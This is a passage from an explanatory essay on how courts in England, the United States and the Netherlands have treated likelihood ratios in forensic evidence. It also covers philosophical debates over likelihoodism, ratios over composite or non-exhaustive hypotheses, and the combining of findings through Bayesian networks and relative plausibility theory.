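The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011), from Jamieson's own organisation, also denies that the court banned the ratio. Its authors had helped to win the appeal and might have been expected to read the ruling broadly, so their narrow reading carries some weight. The commentary quotes the court's remark that reliable data would make it necessary to consider how to use likelihood ratios and explain them to a jury.

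Redmayne and colleagues also read the judgment narrowly. They welcome its demands for disclosure and adequate data, and conclude that, strictly speaking, it binds later courts only on footwear. They think experts without good statistics should still be able to assign ratios, because this keeps phrases such as "moderate support" consistent and lets another expert check each step, as someone did in T's case. Geoffrey Morrison argues in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* (2012) that the framework is a matter of logic and does not depend on databases, although he strongly prefers experts to have them.

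### English rulings after R v T

Five months after *R v T*, the Court of Appeal accepted evidence that used the verbal scale in *R v South* (2011). A footwear examiner had said that marks on envelopes in a burgled house gave "moderately strong" support for the view that the defendant's trainers had made them. He had seen that type of shoe in only 2% of his cases. The court found nothing contrary to *R v T*, because he relied on experience going back to 1982.

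According to defence counsel, the examiner had also said his phrase meant a probability well above 50% that the defendant's shoes had made the marks. That probability depends on the prior odds, yet the court let the evidence stand. An expert who openly reported a ratio might have faced more objections from the court than one who transposed the conditional.

In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the court allowed experts to give opinions without numbers on DNA evidence too. Burglars had tied up and gagged an 83-year-old woman, who died of hypothermia. The laboratory found a tiny mixture of several people's DNA on a chisel in her house. The mixture contained all the components of Kuba Dlugosz's profile, but the experts on both sides agreed that they could not calculate a likelihood ratio. The prosecution expert testified that it was "rare" to find all of someone's components in such a mixture by chance,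 while the defence expert preferred "somewhat unusual".

Dlugosz's lawyers argued that a jury could not assess this evidence without a statistic. The court disagreed, holding that an expert may give an opinion based on experience if the report describes that experience in detail and the jury is told clearly that the opinion has no statistical basis. The judges knew that 17 DNA scientists who examined the same mixture in a published test had reached different conclusions. They accepted that such opinions are subjective but held that this did not make them inadmissible, and they upheld Dlugosz's conviction.

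The prosecution expert had also set out two hypotheses, that Dlugosz's DNA was or was not present, and said that the results supported its presence to a degree he could not quantify. The court called this unhelpful and thought "rare" was enough. But "rare" describes only the denominator of the ratio. The numerator also matters with so little DNA, because some of a true contributor's components may not appear.

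"Rare" is also vague. The defence expert's simulations of three-person mixtures suggested that a non-contributor would match on every component about once in 6,500 times. Those simulations did not model samples as tiny as the one from the chisel, so the figure could not be applied to it, and the jurors had to decide for themselves whether "rare" meant one in fifty or one in thousands.

In another of the three appeals heard together, the trial judge had excluded statistical evidence from David Balding, who had refined a method for analysing DNA mixtures. The remaining expert testimony offered an opinion with no numerical estimate.

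English judges who sit without a jury have been freer to use Bayes' rule. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), one of whom was then a High Court judge, defend the use of probability to explain findings of fact in the family cases *Re D* and *Re L*. They see a "therapeutic" role for Bayesian reasoning in checking and explaining decisions, but do not think it should define how judges decide. This view is not settled even in civil cases. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), about the cause of a fire, the Court of Appeal said that one cannot properly speak of a 25% chance that a past event happened.

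### Rulings from elsewhere

American courts have objected to experts who supply the prior odds. In *State v Skipper* (1994), a Connecticut man was accused of sexually assaulting a girl who had become pregnant. DNA tests gave a likelihood ratio of 3,496 for his paternity, and the expert turned it into a probability of 99.97% by assuming even prior odds. The state's supreme court objected to the 99.97% because it held that assuming even odds was incompatible with the presumption of innocence, and it ordered a new trial.

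New Jersey's supreme court had reversed a conviction in *State v Spann* (1993) because of a similar calculation. The court was more open to Bayes' rule itself and left room for an expert to show jurors the results for a range of prior odds, which is close to what Finkelstein and Fairley wanted.

Courts have also considered whether the software that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures is reliable. In *United States v Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million in favor of the hypothesis that the defendant had contributed to a three-person DNA mixture on a pistol. The trial judge excluded the result, partly because the defendant would have contributed only about 7% of the DNA. A federal appeals court reversed that decision after considering the software's testing, error rates and acceptance among scientists. It did not require jurors to state prior odds before hearing the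 ratio.

The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Jamaica, considered a misused DNA statistic in *Pringle v The Queen* (2003), where the trial judge had committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

In the Netherlands, professional judges decide criminal cases, so Dutch writers worry less about juries and more about how to set out a calculation. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, discuss findings whose possible causes are all rare. With the rough figures for Sally Clark, comparing killing with natural death puts both rarities in the prior odds and leaves a likelihood ratio of 1. If an expert instead compares "she killed them" with "she did not", the prior odds are 1 to 100 million and the likelihood ratio is 73 million. Both calculations give the same posterior odds, but a judge who remembers only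 "73 million" will badly overrate the evidence. Mackor and Prakken suggest that putting both rarities in the prior odds is less likely to cause this mistake.

### The ratio, the rule or the data?

| Ruling | What it concerned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Adams* (1996, 1997) | Bayes' rule as a procedure for jurors | Rejected |
| *Doheny and Adams* (1996) | How to explain a random-match probability | Accepted as a count of matching men |
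| *R v T* (2010) | A likelihood ratio with undisclosed working and weak data | Rejected for footwear |
| *South* (2011), *Dlugosz* (2013) | Opinions from experience, without a calculated ratio | Accepted |
| *Skipper* (1994), *Spann* (1993) | An expert's assumption of even prior odds | Rejected |
| *Gissantaner* (2021) | The reliability of software that calculates the ratio | Accepted |

Of these cases, only *R v T* restricts the use of likelihood ratios, and a good database and a full report would answer both of the court's main complaints. The objections in *Adams* concern putting numbers on an alibi and a failed identification, which no laboratory can measure, so better data would not answer them. None of these courts held that a jury that hears a likelihood ratio must apply Bayes' rule.

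## Does a likelihood ratio mean anything without prior probabilities?

The judges in *R v T* treated the likelihood ratio as part of "a Bayesian approach", but some of the ratio's strongest supporters, called likelihoodists, reject Bayesian methods. They hold that the ratio measures evidence without any need for prior probabilities. If they are right, an expert can report a ratio and a court can understand it without anyone mentioning Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the ratio may depend on unstated prior probabilities.

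### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the central principle, the law of likelihood, in 1965. The statisticians Anthony Edwards and Richard Royall later wrote books developing the approach. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, divides the law into two parts:

- Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if P(E|H₁) is greater than P(E|H₂), and not otherwise.
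- The ratio P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂) measures how strongly E favours H₁ over H₂.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Titelbaum quotes, uses Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations to show where likelihoods are useful. Nobody can work out a prior probability for Einstein's theory of gravity from frequencies, because there is no collection of universes in which to count how often it is true. But Eddington could work out how probable his observations were under Einstein's theory and under Newton's.

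People who disagree about whether a hypothesis is true can still agree on how probable a finding would be if the hypothesis were true. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, considers the hypothesis that 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts. Even someone who finds this absurd can accept that, if it is true, a randomly chosen philosophy undergraduate has a 25% probability of being an introvert.

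Royall separated three questions: what the data support, what to believe, and what to do. A likelihood ratio is enough to answer only the first. Deciding what to believe also requires prior odds, and deciding what to do requires some view of the consequences of being wrong.

In one of Royall's examples, someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled pack. The probability of this is 1/52 if the pack is ordinary, and 1 if it is a trick pack in which every card is the ace of diamonds. The likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick pack, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the pack is a trick one. Likelihoodists see no conflict. The card supports the trick pack over the ordinary one, but the pack is still probably ordinary because trick packs are rare.

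This separation suits a trial, where the expert addresses support and the fact-finder decides what to believe and do. David Kaye applies it to *R v T* in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012). He argues that Bayes' rule can motivate the ratio, but that reporting one doesn't make an expert a Bayesian. A likelihoodist, who does not use the rule to reach conclusions about hypotheses, would find it entirely appropriate to report the ratio alone.

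Kaye's argument works as long as likelihoodists and Bayesians would report the same number, even if likelihoodism is not the best theory of evidence. The argument does not show that any particular ratio is correct, and Kaye notes that a likelihoodist could still doubt the examiner's figure of 100.

### How often can a high ratio mislead?

A likelihood ratio also has a property that involves no prior probabilities. If the defence hypothesis is true and the expert has both probabilities right, the probability of getting a ratio of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*. This rule, named after Turing, holds for any kind of finding, and SWGDAM applies it to DNA.

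In symbols, if S is the set of all possible findings with a ratio of at least *k*, then

P(S|Hd) ≤ P(S|Hp)/k ≤ 1/k,

because every finding in S is at least *k* times as probable under Hp as under Hd, and P(S|Hp) cannot be more than 1.

The bloodstain example reaches the limit exactly. If the blood came from someone else, the defendant has a 1/1,000 probability of sharing the feature, so the probability of a ratio of 1,000 is also 1/1,000. The limit also lets laboratories detect a bad method. The badly calibrated method described earlier gave a ratio of 100 to 10% of different-source pairs, when no more than 1% should get one, so its probabilities must be wrong.

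The guarantee is about the probability of the finding, not the probability that a particular person is the source, and it applies to one comparison at a time. A laboratory that compares a stain with 10,000 innocent people in a database could therefore expect up to ten likelihood ratios of 1,000 or more.

The hypotheses also have to be fixed before anyone sees the findings. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this point in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), drawing on a 1972 review by the statistician George Barnard. Barnard wrote that there is always a rival hypothesis under which things had to turn out as they did. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin ten times can then invent the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. The likelihood ratio for that hypothesis against the fair coin is 1,024 every time. If the hypothesis is chosen in advance, a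 fair coin has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a ratio that high.

Mayo's favourite example is a researcher who keeps measuring something until the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Such a result is certain to occur eventually, even if the true average is zero. At that point the best-fitting rival value makes the data almost seven times as probable as zero does. If the researcher had chosen the rival value before starting, the limit of 1/*k* would hold however long the measuring went on.

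Mayo argues from these examples that nobody can judge evidence without asking how often the method would mislead. Strict likelihoodists refuse to consider this error rate once the data are in, because they count only the observed data. Forensic scientists don't have to choose between these views, because ENFSI asks experts to settle the hypotheses before they see any results, and laboratories can test their methods on known pairs and then report the ratio for the case.

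### Is a ratio of 100 the same strength everywhere?

Hacking himself gave up the law of likelihood in 1972, in a review (quoted by Mayo) of Edwards's book. He imagined an army that captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176 and knows the numbers start at 1. If the enemy has made N tanks, the probability of capturing that one is 1/N, so the best-supported total is 2,176. The likelihood ratio for 2,176 tanks over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4.

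A measurement of some length could give the same likelihood ratio for one value over another as a different finding gives. Hacking was not inclined to say that the two findings gave equal support, and he concluded that he could not take the number "as an objective measure of anything".

This matters to courts because verbal scales apply the same grades to DNA, glass and shoe marks, which would be misleading if a ratio of 100 meant one thing for glass and another for shoes. Bayes' rule gives the best reason to think the meaning is the same. Under the rule, a ratio of 1.4 multiplies the odds by 1.4, whether it concerns tanks or lengths and whatever the prior odds. The scale therefore has a common meaning without anyone choosing prior odds, but much of that meaning comes from the rule that strict likelihoodists want to do without. The limit of 1/*k* also holds in both cases, though it is only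 an upper limit.

### Can a ratio tell anyone what to believe?

The most serious objection to likelihoodism is that it assesses evidence without guiding belief or action. In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, Gandenberger (2014) argues that an adequate method for science must guide people's commitments to hypotheses, and proves that no rule based only on likelihoods meets some minimal requirements for doing this. In his later article *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, he concludes that there is no good way to move from assessments of evidence to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities.

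Tokhadze illustrates the problem with a machine that holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9. The machine either selects at random, with a 50% chance for each ticket, or is built to select the same set every time. On the first run it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of this is 1/1,024 if the machine is random and 1 if it was built to select those four. The likelihood ratio of 1,024 favours the hypothesis that the selection was fixed, but the run gives no reason to believe it, because any other selection would have favoured a fixed set just as strongly.

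Suppose likelihoodists adopted a rule that people should believe the favoured hypothesis once the likelihood ratio passes some threshold. Whatever the threshold, a machine with enough tickets would produce a ratio above it on the first run.

Tokhadze replies by letting the threshold depend on the context. With a threshold slightly above 1,024, one run would not be enough. A second run with the same four tickets would raise the ratio to about a million, which would be overwhelming evidence that the selection is fixed.

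But setting the threshold sensibly requires at least a rough view of the prior odds, because by Bayes' rule a hypothesis becomes more probable than its rival when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it. Tokhadze largely accepts this, since his own account of belief relies on the odds form of Bayes' rule. He argues that people can compare two hypotheses, and judge them about equally plausible, without assigning a probability to either.

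Gandenberger is right about belief, but he is objecting to a method presented as complete. An expert's report is not presented that way, because the expert advises and someone with the rest of the evidence decides. His objection would be decisive only against a fact-finder who tried to convict on the ratio alone.

Experts do have a reason to be careful about their wording. Tokhadze describes a tuberculosis test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the person has the disease. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, well above the cut-off of 8 that likelihoodists usually use for strong evidence. But only about 9 people in 100,000 in England develop tuberculosis in a year, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a less than 1% chance of having it. A juror who hears "strong support" may well take it as advice about what to believe.

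Sober, himself a likelihoodist, would use prior probabilities for the tuberculosis test, because good data support them. He falls back on likelihoods when there are no such data. Some forensic questions, such as how many men in a region share a DNA profile, can also be answered from good data. But data will seldom show how probable it is that a particular neighbour is telling the truth.

### An alternative that covers several people

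So far, each hypothesis has determined the probability of the finding. Prior probabilities are harder to avoid when a hypothesis covers several possibilities and the probability of the finding differs among them.

Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene matches the defendant. If the DNA is the defendant's, the match is certain. The probability of a match is 1 in a million if the DNA came from an unrelated stranger, and 1 in 10,000 if it came from the defendant's brother. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000,000 when the alternative source is a stranger and 10,000 when it is the brother.

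What is the ratio if the defence hypothesis is simply that the DNA came from someone else? The expert has to average the two probabilities, with a weight *w* for the brother and 1 − *w* for strangers:

P(E|Hd) = w × (1/10,000) + (1 − w) × (1/1,000,000).

| Weight on the brother | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 500,000 |
| 10% | about 92,000 |
| 50% | about 20,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

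Statisticians call a ratio that averages over possibilities in this way a Bayes factor. The weight is a prior probability, the probability before the DNA result that the brother was the source if the defendant was not. A weight of 1% halves the ratio, because the brother is 100 times as likely as a stranger to have the profile.

So a likelihood ratio can contain prior probabilities after all, though only for the possibilities within one hypothesis.

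Such weights are often harmless. Even "someone else in the town" covers thousands of people, and a random-match probability is in effect an average over all of them. Nobody objects, because the laboratory has no reason to think one townsperson is more likely than another to have the feature. The glass model described earlier also averages over the possible means of a window, but its weights come from measurements of other windows. Sober could accept those weights, since data support them.

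The weight for the brother, by contrast, depends on the rest of the case. If he is one of 10,000 equally likely alternatives, the ratio is about 990,000. If the burglar used a family key, the brother might deserve a weight of 50% or more. An expert who chooses the weight makes a judgement that belongs to the fact-finder, and a court that hears only "500,000" cannot tell that the expert has made it.

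The expert can avoid this by reporting separate ratios, 1,000,000 against an unrelated person and 10,000 against the brother. Nothing is lost, because anyone who later settles on a weight can recover the combined figure:

1/LR = w/10,000 + (1 − w)/1,000,000.

Separate ratios also keep the limit on how often evidence misleads accurate. If the expert reports a single ratio of 500,000, the limit suggests that such a ratio would arise by chance at most once in 500,000 times, but this is correct only on average over the two possibilities. If the brother is the source, the probability that the defendant will get this ratio is 1 in 10,000.

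The drawback is that the list of ratios may be long, covering half-brothers, cousins and so on, and each side will quote the one it prefers. *Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, a set of University of Washington slides, teaches forensic students that choosing the right pair of hypotheses can be just as important as the DNA analysis. An expert can keep the list short by including only relatives whom somebody in the case has a reason to mention, but it is often better to test the brother.

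### When both hypotheses may be false

Separate ratios also have a problem, because neither pair of hypotheses covers every possibility. "The defendant or the brother" leaves out strangers, and "the defendant or a stranger" leaves out the brother.

Titelbaum uses the card game Hearts to argue that the law of likelihood can fail in such cases. A player receives a card face down. The two of hearts would be a slight nuisance, any other heart or the queen of spades would be real trouble, and the other 38 cards are harmless. Someone then sees that the card is a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if the card is the nuisance and 12/13 if it is trouble, so the likelihood ratio slightly favours the nuisance, but Titelbaum thinks the evidence obviously favours trouble.

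Both sides are partly right. The odds on trouble against the nuisance fall from 13:1 to 12:1, as the likelihood ratio implies. But the probability of trouble rises from 25% to 92%, because the glimpse rules out all the harmless cards. The likelihood ratio for trouble against no trouble is 36, but calculating it requires the prior probabilities of the other cards.

The same thing can happen with forensic evidence. Suppose the defendant has an identical twin, and either of them or any of 9,999 other people could have left some DNA. The likelihood ratio comparing the twins is 1, yet a match with a profile found in one person in a million raises the probability that the defendant is the source from about 0.01% to almost 50%. Fenton, Berger and colleagues (2014) point out in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value* that a ratio of 1 guarantees that the evidence is neutral only when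 one hypothesis is the negation of the other.

They apply this to the case of Barry George. In *George v R* (2007), the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for murdering Jill Dando because of the evidence about a particle of firearm residue found in his coat pocket. The particle was about a hundredth of a millimetre across, and police had taken the coat about a year after the shooting. At the trial the scientist, Robin Keeley, called each possible route of innocent contamination "most unlikely". Nobody told the jury that a particle from the murder weapon was just as unlikely to be there a year later.

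After the trial, a forensic statistician named Ian Evett helped Keeley to assess both sides:

| What the laboratory might find | Probability if George shot Dando | Probability if he did not |
|---|---|---|
| No particles | 99 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| One or a few | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Many | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One of these two hypotheses must be true, since George either shot her or did not. With Keeley's figures, the particle was neutral. But other passages in the judgment use other hypotheses. A 2006 report by the Forensic Science Service compared the hypothesis that George was the killer with the hypothesis that he had "nothing to do with the incident", which leaves out the possibility that he was involved but was not the killer. The court also wrote that the particle was no more likely to have come from a gun fired by George than from some other source.

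That statement about the particle's origin need not mean that the finding was neutral. Suppose innocent contamination had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a particle, whether or not George was guilty, and firing the gun had a separate 1 in 100 chance of leaving one. The probability of finding a particle was then 1% if he was innocent and almost 2% if he was guilty, because in that case it could have come from either source. The likelihood ratio is about 2, which is weak evidence against him.

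The court corrected one misuse of probability but made another when it concluded that there was "an even chance" that the particle came from innocent contamination. Equal probabilities for the finding do not imply this unless the other evidence left George's guilt evenly balanced.

Fenton and colleagues conclude that the particle may still have supported the prosecution. Their general point is sound, but it does little to justify the conviction. In *Barry George case* (2013), a post about the paper, they take no position on the case as a whole. They also concede that the particle may have been weaker evidence than the jury was led to believe, which may be reason enough to doubt the original verdict. The jury at the retrial did not hear about the particle and acquitted George.

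A recent Dutch case shows the opposite danger, a huge ratio for a pair that leaves out an innocent explanation. Mackor and Prakken describe a couple who were in 56 car-park collisions in 74 months and stood trial for insurance fraud. A government expert compared these hypotheses:

- The couple had a normal risk of accidents, and many of the collisions had a systematic cause.
- The couple had an extremely high risk of accidents, and all the collisions were accidental.

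The expert put the ratio at more than a million. Neither hypothesis allows for a couple with a normal risk who were extraordinarily unlucky. The expert also assumed, without saying so in the report, that under the fraud hypothesis the couple caused exactly 56 collisions on purpose. Very few drivers would do that, so the assumption raises the ratio and lowers the prior odds. The couple were convicted and lost an appeal, although the evidence also included witnesses who described the same method in every collision.

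Mackor and Prakken argue that experts should report on a pair of hypotheses only if they can reasonably treat it as covering every possibility, because otherwise a court can conclude nothing about the probability of either one. They would also let experts comment on prior odds for rare events because, as in the Sally Clark example, an event's rarity can be included in either the likelihood ratio or the prior odds. This argument is persuasive when the prior odds rest on accident or mortality statistics, but it does not entitle an expert to assess the witnesses.

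The ban on comparing two hypotheses that leave out other explanations is too strict. Suppose a fact-finder puts the posterior odds between two hypotheses at 3 to 1. The favoured hypothesis cannot have a probability above 75%, because any other explanation can only take probability away from those two. A comparison with a single innocent explanation can therefore show that a case is too weak, but it cannot show by itself that a case is strong enough.

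The ban would also rule out separate ratios for the brother and the stranger, which are clearer than one blended figure. The hypotheses should together cover the realistic possibilities, even if no single pair does. In the DNA example, the expert could report that a match is certain if the DNA is the defendant's, has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if it is the brother's, and has a probability of 1 in a million if it is an unrelated person's. The court could then consider whether the brother is a serious possibility.

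## How can a court combine a likelihood ratio with other evidence?

A court usually has to weigh a forensic finding together with witness testimony, perhaps an alibi, and often other laboratory results to reach one verdict. Even if every expert reports the right likelihood ratio, the court can still combine the ratios incorrectly, because the joint weight of two findings depends on how they are connected.

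### When ratios multiply

Suppose a burglar leaves a size 11 shoe mark, and a street camera films a tall man leaving the house. The defendant is tall and wears size 11. If he was the burglar, both findings were bound to occur. Of the other men who could have done it, one in 10 wears size 11 and one in 5 is tall (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 for the shoe size and 5 for the height.

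If height had nothing to do with shoe size, one in 50 of the other men would have both features, and the joint ratio would be 10 × 5 = 50. But tall men tend to have big feet. If 60% of the men who wear size 11 are tall, then 6% of the other men (0.1 × 0.6) have both features, and the joint ratio is 1/0.06, or about 17.

For any two findings E₁ and E₂, the rule is

joint ratio = [P(E₁|Hp) / P(E₁|Hd)] × [P(E₂|E₁, Hp) / P(E₂|E₁, Hd)].

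The right-hand fraction is the ratio for the second finding among people who already show the first. Once the court has taken the shoe size into account, the height contributes a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, rather than 5. The order makes no difference. If the court starts with the height, the first factor is 5. Since 30% of the tall men wear size 11, the shoe size then contributes a factor of 3.3, and the product is again about 17.

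A court can multiply separate ratios only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. This means that if someone already knew whether the defendant was the burglar, learning his shoe size would tell them nothing more about his height. Multiplying ratios for dependent findings can also understate the evidence. If the mark had been size 6, which one man in 10 wears, and only 2% of those men were tall, the joint ratio would be 500.

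A witness's evidence can also depend on laboratory results. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) gives an example in which a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness places the suspect at the scene. If she doesn't know about the match, the probability that she identifies him is 0.5 if the DNA is his and 0.1 if it is not. Her evidence then has a ratio of 5, and the combined ratio is 500. If she knows about the match, she is more likely to identify him whether or not the DNA is his. The probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.3, so her ratio falls to 3 and the combined ratio to 300.

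If she fails to recognise him, knowing about the match instead makes her evidence stronger. Her failure would reduce the ratio from 100 to about 56 if she had not heard about the match, but to about 14 if she had, because she would have resisted a strong suggestion that he was the man.

### Why the overlap is easy to miss

In the burglary with the shoe mark, the footwear examiner correctly reports a likelihood ratio of 10 and the image analyst correctly reports one of 5. To combine them, the court also needs to know what share of size 11 wearers are tall, which neither expert had any reason to report.

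When combining two findings, it helps to ask how surprising the second would be if the first had an innocent explanation. If some other man with size 11 feet left the mark, it would hardly be surprising that he was tall. A juror who multiplies the likelihood ratios of 10 and 5 for shoe size and height without asking this overrates the evidence, and so does one who feels that two independent experts must be far better than one.

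Most people can answer that question about feet and height from everyday experience, but they need someone with data to tell them whether two kinds of fibre usually occur in the same garment, or whether writers who form one letter in an unusual way tend to form another unusually as well.

### When should the expert do the combining?

The Forensic Science Regulator warns that if no suitable expert combines the findings, an investigator or fact-finder may not be able to tell whether they are independent, and may count the same information twice. It also warns that an expert who combines them may overstep into the fact-finder's role.

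Under the Regulator's 2026 guidance, an expert should consider, before combining findings, whether the findings address the same issue and the same pair of hypotheses. Glass, fibres and shoe marks, for example, may all bear on whether the suspect forced his way into a house. The expert must also be competent to evaluate the combination, which normally means having experience with each kind of evidence. If the findings conflict, so that together they are weaker than the strongest of them alone, the report should make that clear.

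Combining findings can also let the expert answer a higher-level question, such as what someone did rather than who left a trace. The Regulator gives the example of a fingermark made in blood. The ridges help to show whose finger made the mark, and the blood helps to show whose blood it is. Together, they can help to show what the person who left the mark did.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for repeated findings of the same kind can overstate the evidence. A burglar's shoe may leave marks in the hall and in the bedroom. If one shoe in five has that sole pattern, the ratio for the pattern is 5. A second mark from the same shoe does not raise it to 25, because whoever left the first mark would leave the same pattern again. *Combining forensic evidence*, a University of Amsterdam thesis, uses two shoe marks as an example of findings that usually need to be evaluated together. It advises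 experts to combine findings before reporting them if they think the court would otherwise lose their knowledge of how the findings depend on each other.

These considerations suggest that an expert can combine findings when the connection between them is a matter of expertise, while the court still judges how honest the neighbour is or how good the alibi is. If a laboratory result is connected to a witness's evidence, as in Fenton and Neil's example, the lawyers can bring this out by asking when the witness heard about the DNA.

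A court cannot multiply a likelihood ratio for the source of a stain by one for an alibi, because they are about different questions. To combine them, someone has to work out how the two questions are linked.

### Drawing the links: Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the links between facts and findings. Each fact or finding is a point with a table of probabilities, and arrows run from it to whatever it directly affects. Software then calculates how any piece of evidence changes the probability of any hypothesis in the network.

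Suppose the defendant in the bloodstain case says that he cut himself on the same window when visiting a few days earlier. The owner of the house testifies that there was no blood there on the evening of the burglary. The question is now whether he broke the window. Assume that:

- if he broke it, the blood is his and is fresh;
- if someone else broke it, there is a 1% probability that the stain is old and his, and otherwise it is the real burglar's, who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the feature with the defendant;
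- the owner would testify as she did with a probability of 0.9 if there was no old stain, and 0.1 if there was one.

The network has an arrow from "there was an old stain" to the blood match and another to the owner's testimony. Without her testimony, the ratio for the match is 1/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91. Her testimony alone has a ratio of about 1, because a clean window in the evening has almost no bearing on who broke it that night. Multiplying would leave the total at about 91. But the two together have a ratio of

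0.9 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 480,

because she makes the defendant's innocent explanation much less probable. Here is what happens if the probability of the old stain is different:

| Probability of an old stain of his, if someone else broke the window | Ratio for the match | Ratio for the match and the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500 | about 900 |
| 1% | about 91 | about 480 |
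| 10% | about 10 | about 83 |

Fenton and Neil argue that real evidence usually consists of several findings connected to the main hypothesis through other uncertain facts, and that no simple formula then gives the likelihood ratio. Even a DNA match depends on whether someone collected and tested the sample properly. They recommend Bayesian network software, which calculates the posterior odds from any prior odds and then divides by the prior odds to get the ratio. In one of their networks, the ratio is 94.79 whether the prior probability is 1 in 1,001 or one half. Bozza and colleagues add that a scientist may use a network in this way without taking over the court's job of assigning the prior odds.

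The network does use probabilities for the intermediate facts, such as the 1% for the old stain. In this example, that figure depends on whether the defendant visited, which is for the fact-finder to decide. A scientist who chose the figure and reported only "480" would be deciding part of the case. The table avoids this by showing the result for several values.

In this approach, the laboratory's ratio becomes one entry in a larger calculation. Combining the evidence does not require prior odds on the main hypothesis, so a court can formally apply Bayes' rule at that step but does not have to. Fenton and Neil still think it is a mistake to separate the ratio from Bayes' rule, because in their view only the rule makes the ratio a measure of evidence. A court can accept this view without putting a number on the prior odds.

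The main difficulty with a network is finding the probabilities it needs. A fact that depends on five other yes-or-no facts needs 32 of them. Bozza and colleagues report Anne Ruth Mackor's objection that criminal courts usually have no reliable statistics for prior odds. They reply that a judge can arrive at a number by comparison. A probability of 10% means finding a hypothesis as probable as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Once the judge has stated the number, the parties can challenge it, but two careful judges may still choose 1% and 10% for the old stain, which give likelihood ratios of 480 and 83. Networks are therefore most useful for groups of forensic findings with data behind them, and for working out which facts matter. A network for a whole case may produce a precise figure based mostly on guesses.

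### Comparing explanations: relative plausibility

The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think this approach misdescribes what fact-finders do. In their relative plausibility theory, the parties offer competing explanations of the events, and the judge or jury weighs them against each other or constructs its own. Allen and Pardo (2023) write in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* that a civil court compares the explanations directly. In a criminal case, there is reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation or the defendant has one, even one less plausible than the prosecution's.

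The theory fits the example of the old stain well. A fact-finder who compares whole accounts will notice at once, without a network, that the defendant's story can now be true only if the owner is mistaken or lying. Someone who gave each item its own ratio and multiplied them would miss this. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, a commentary on the theory, concludes that the theory is a better model than probability of how advocates present cases and how jurors process information, while probability is useful for modelling relevance and prejudice.

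Allen and Leiter (2001), in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, start from the principle that "ought" implies "can", so advice on how to reason is no good if people cannot follow it. Jurors can compare stories, but they cannot fill in a table of 32 probabilities. This is a strong objection to making jurors calculate, though it does not apply to an expert with software.

Each explanation of the evidence has to account for the reported ratio. If a stranger left the blood, the defendant shares the blood feature by a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the trial where the blood is the only evidence, the stranger is still a plausible explanation because about ten other townspeople share the feature, so the court should acquit. The court doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule formally to reach this conclusion. Allen and Pardo accept that probabilistic reasoning has a role,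 but not that it should govern the whole process.

The greatest weakness of relative plausibility theory is that it gives no guidance on how large a coincidence an innocent explanation can contain before it stops being plausible. Dahlman, in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, distinguishes twelve meanings of the word, all of which he thinks can be expressed as probabilities, and warns that the ambiguity threatens the principle of treating like cases alike. Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, questions whether legal proof is comparative at all. The evidence for the theory is also thin. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree with the theory's conclusion but complains that its supporters offer no testable hypotheses and no data.

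Critics of probabilistic accounts often raise the conjunction problem, which arises in cases that have several elements. Suppose a claimant has to prove two independent points, each with a probability of 70%. Each point passes a 50% threshold, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. This matters for forensic evidence because the source of a trace is usually only one part of a case. Schwartz and Sober argue that comparing whole explanations does not avoid the problem.

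Aitken, Taroni and Bozza (2022), in *Evidence, probability and relative plausibility*, defend the probabilistic approach against its critics. Allen and Pardo quote them as saying that the rules of probability are the only way to combine uncertainties, and call this claim highly improbable. The two sides disagree less if they are answering different questions. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, compares the two approaches to two descriptions of a computer program, one of what it does (sort numbers) and one of the procedure it uses. Similarly, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability supplies a way to do it consistently.

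Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. If judgements of plausibility follow a few rules, such as never counting the same evidence twice and reaching the same answer whichever item comes first, they can be rewritten as probabilities. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds. Fact-finders don't have to calculate anything, and Lazic allows them to assess connected items as a group, so Bayes' rule serves as a standard for criticising their reasoning rather than a procedure.

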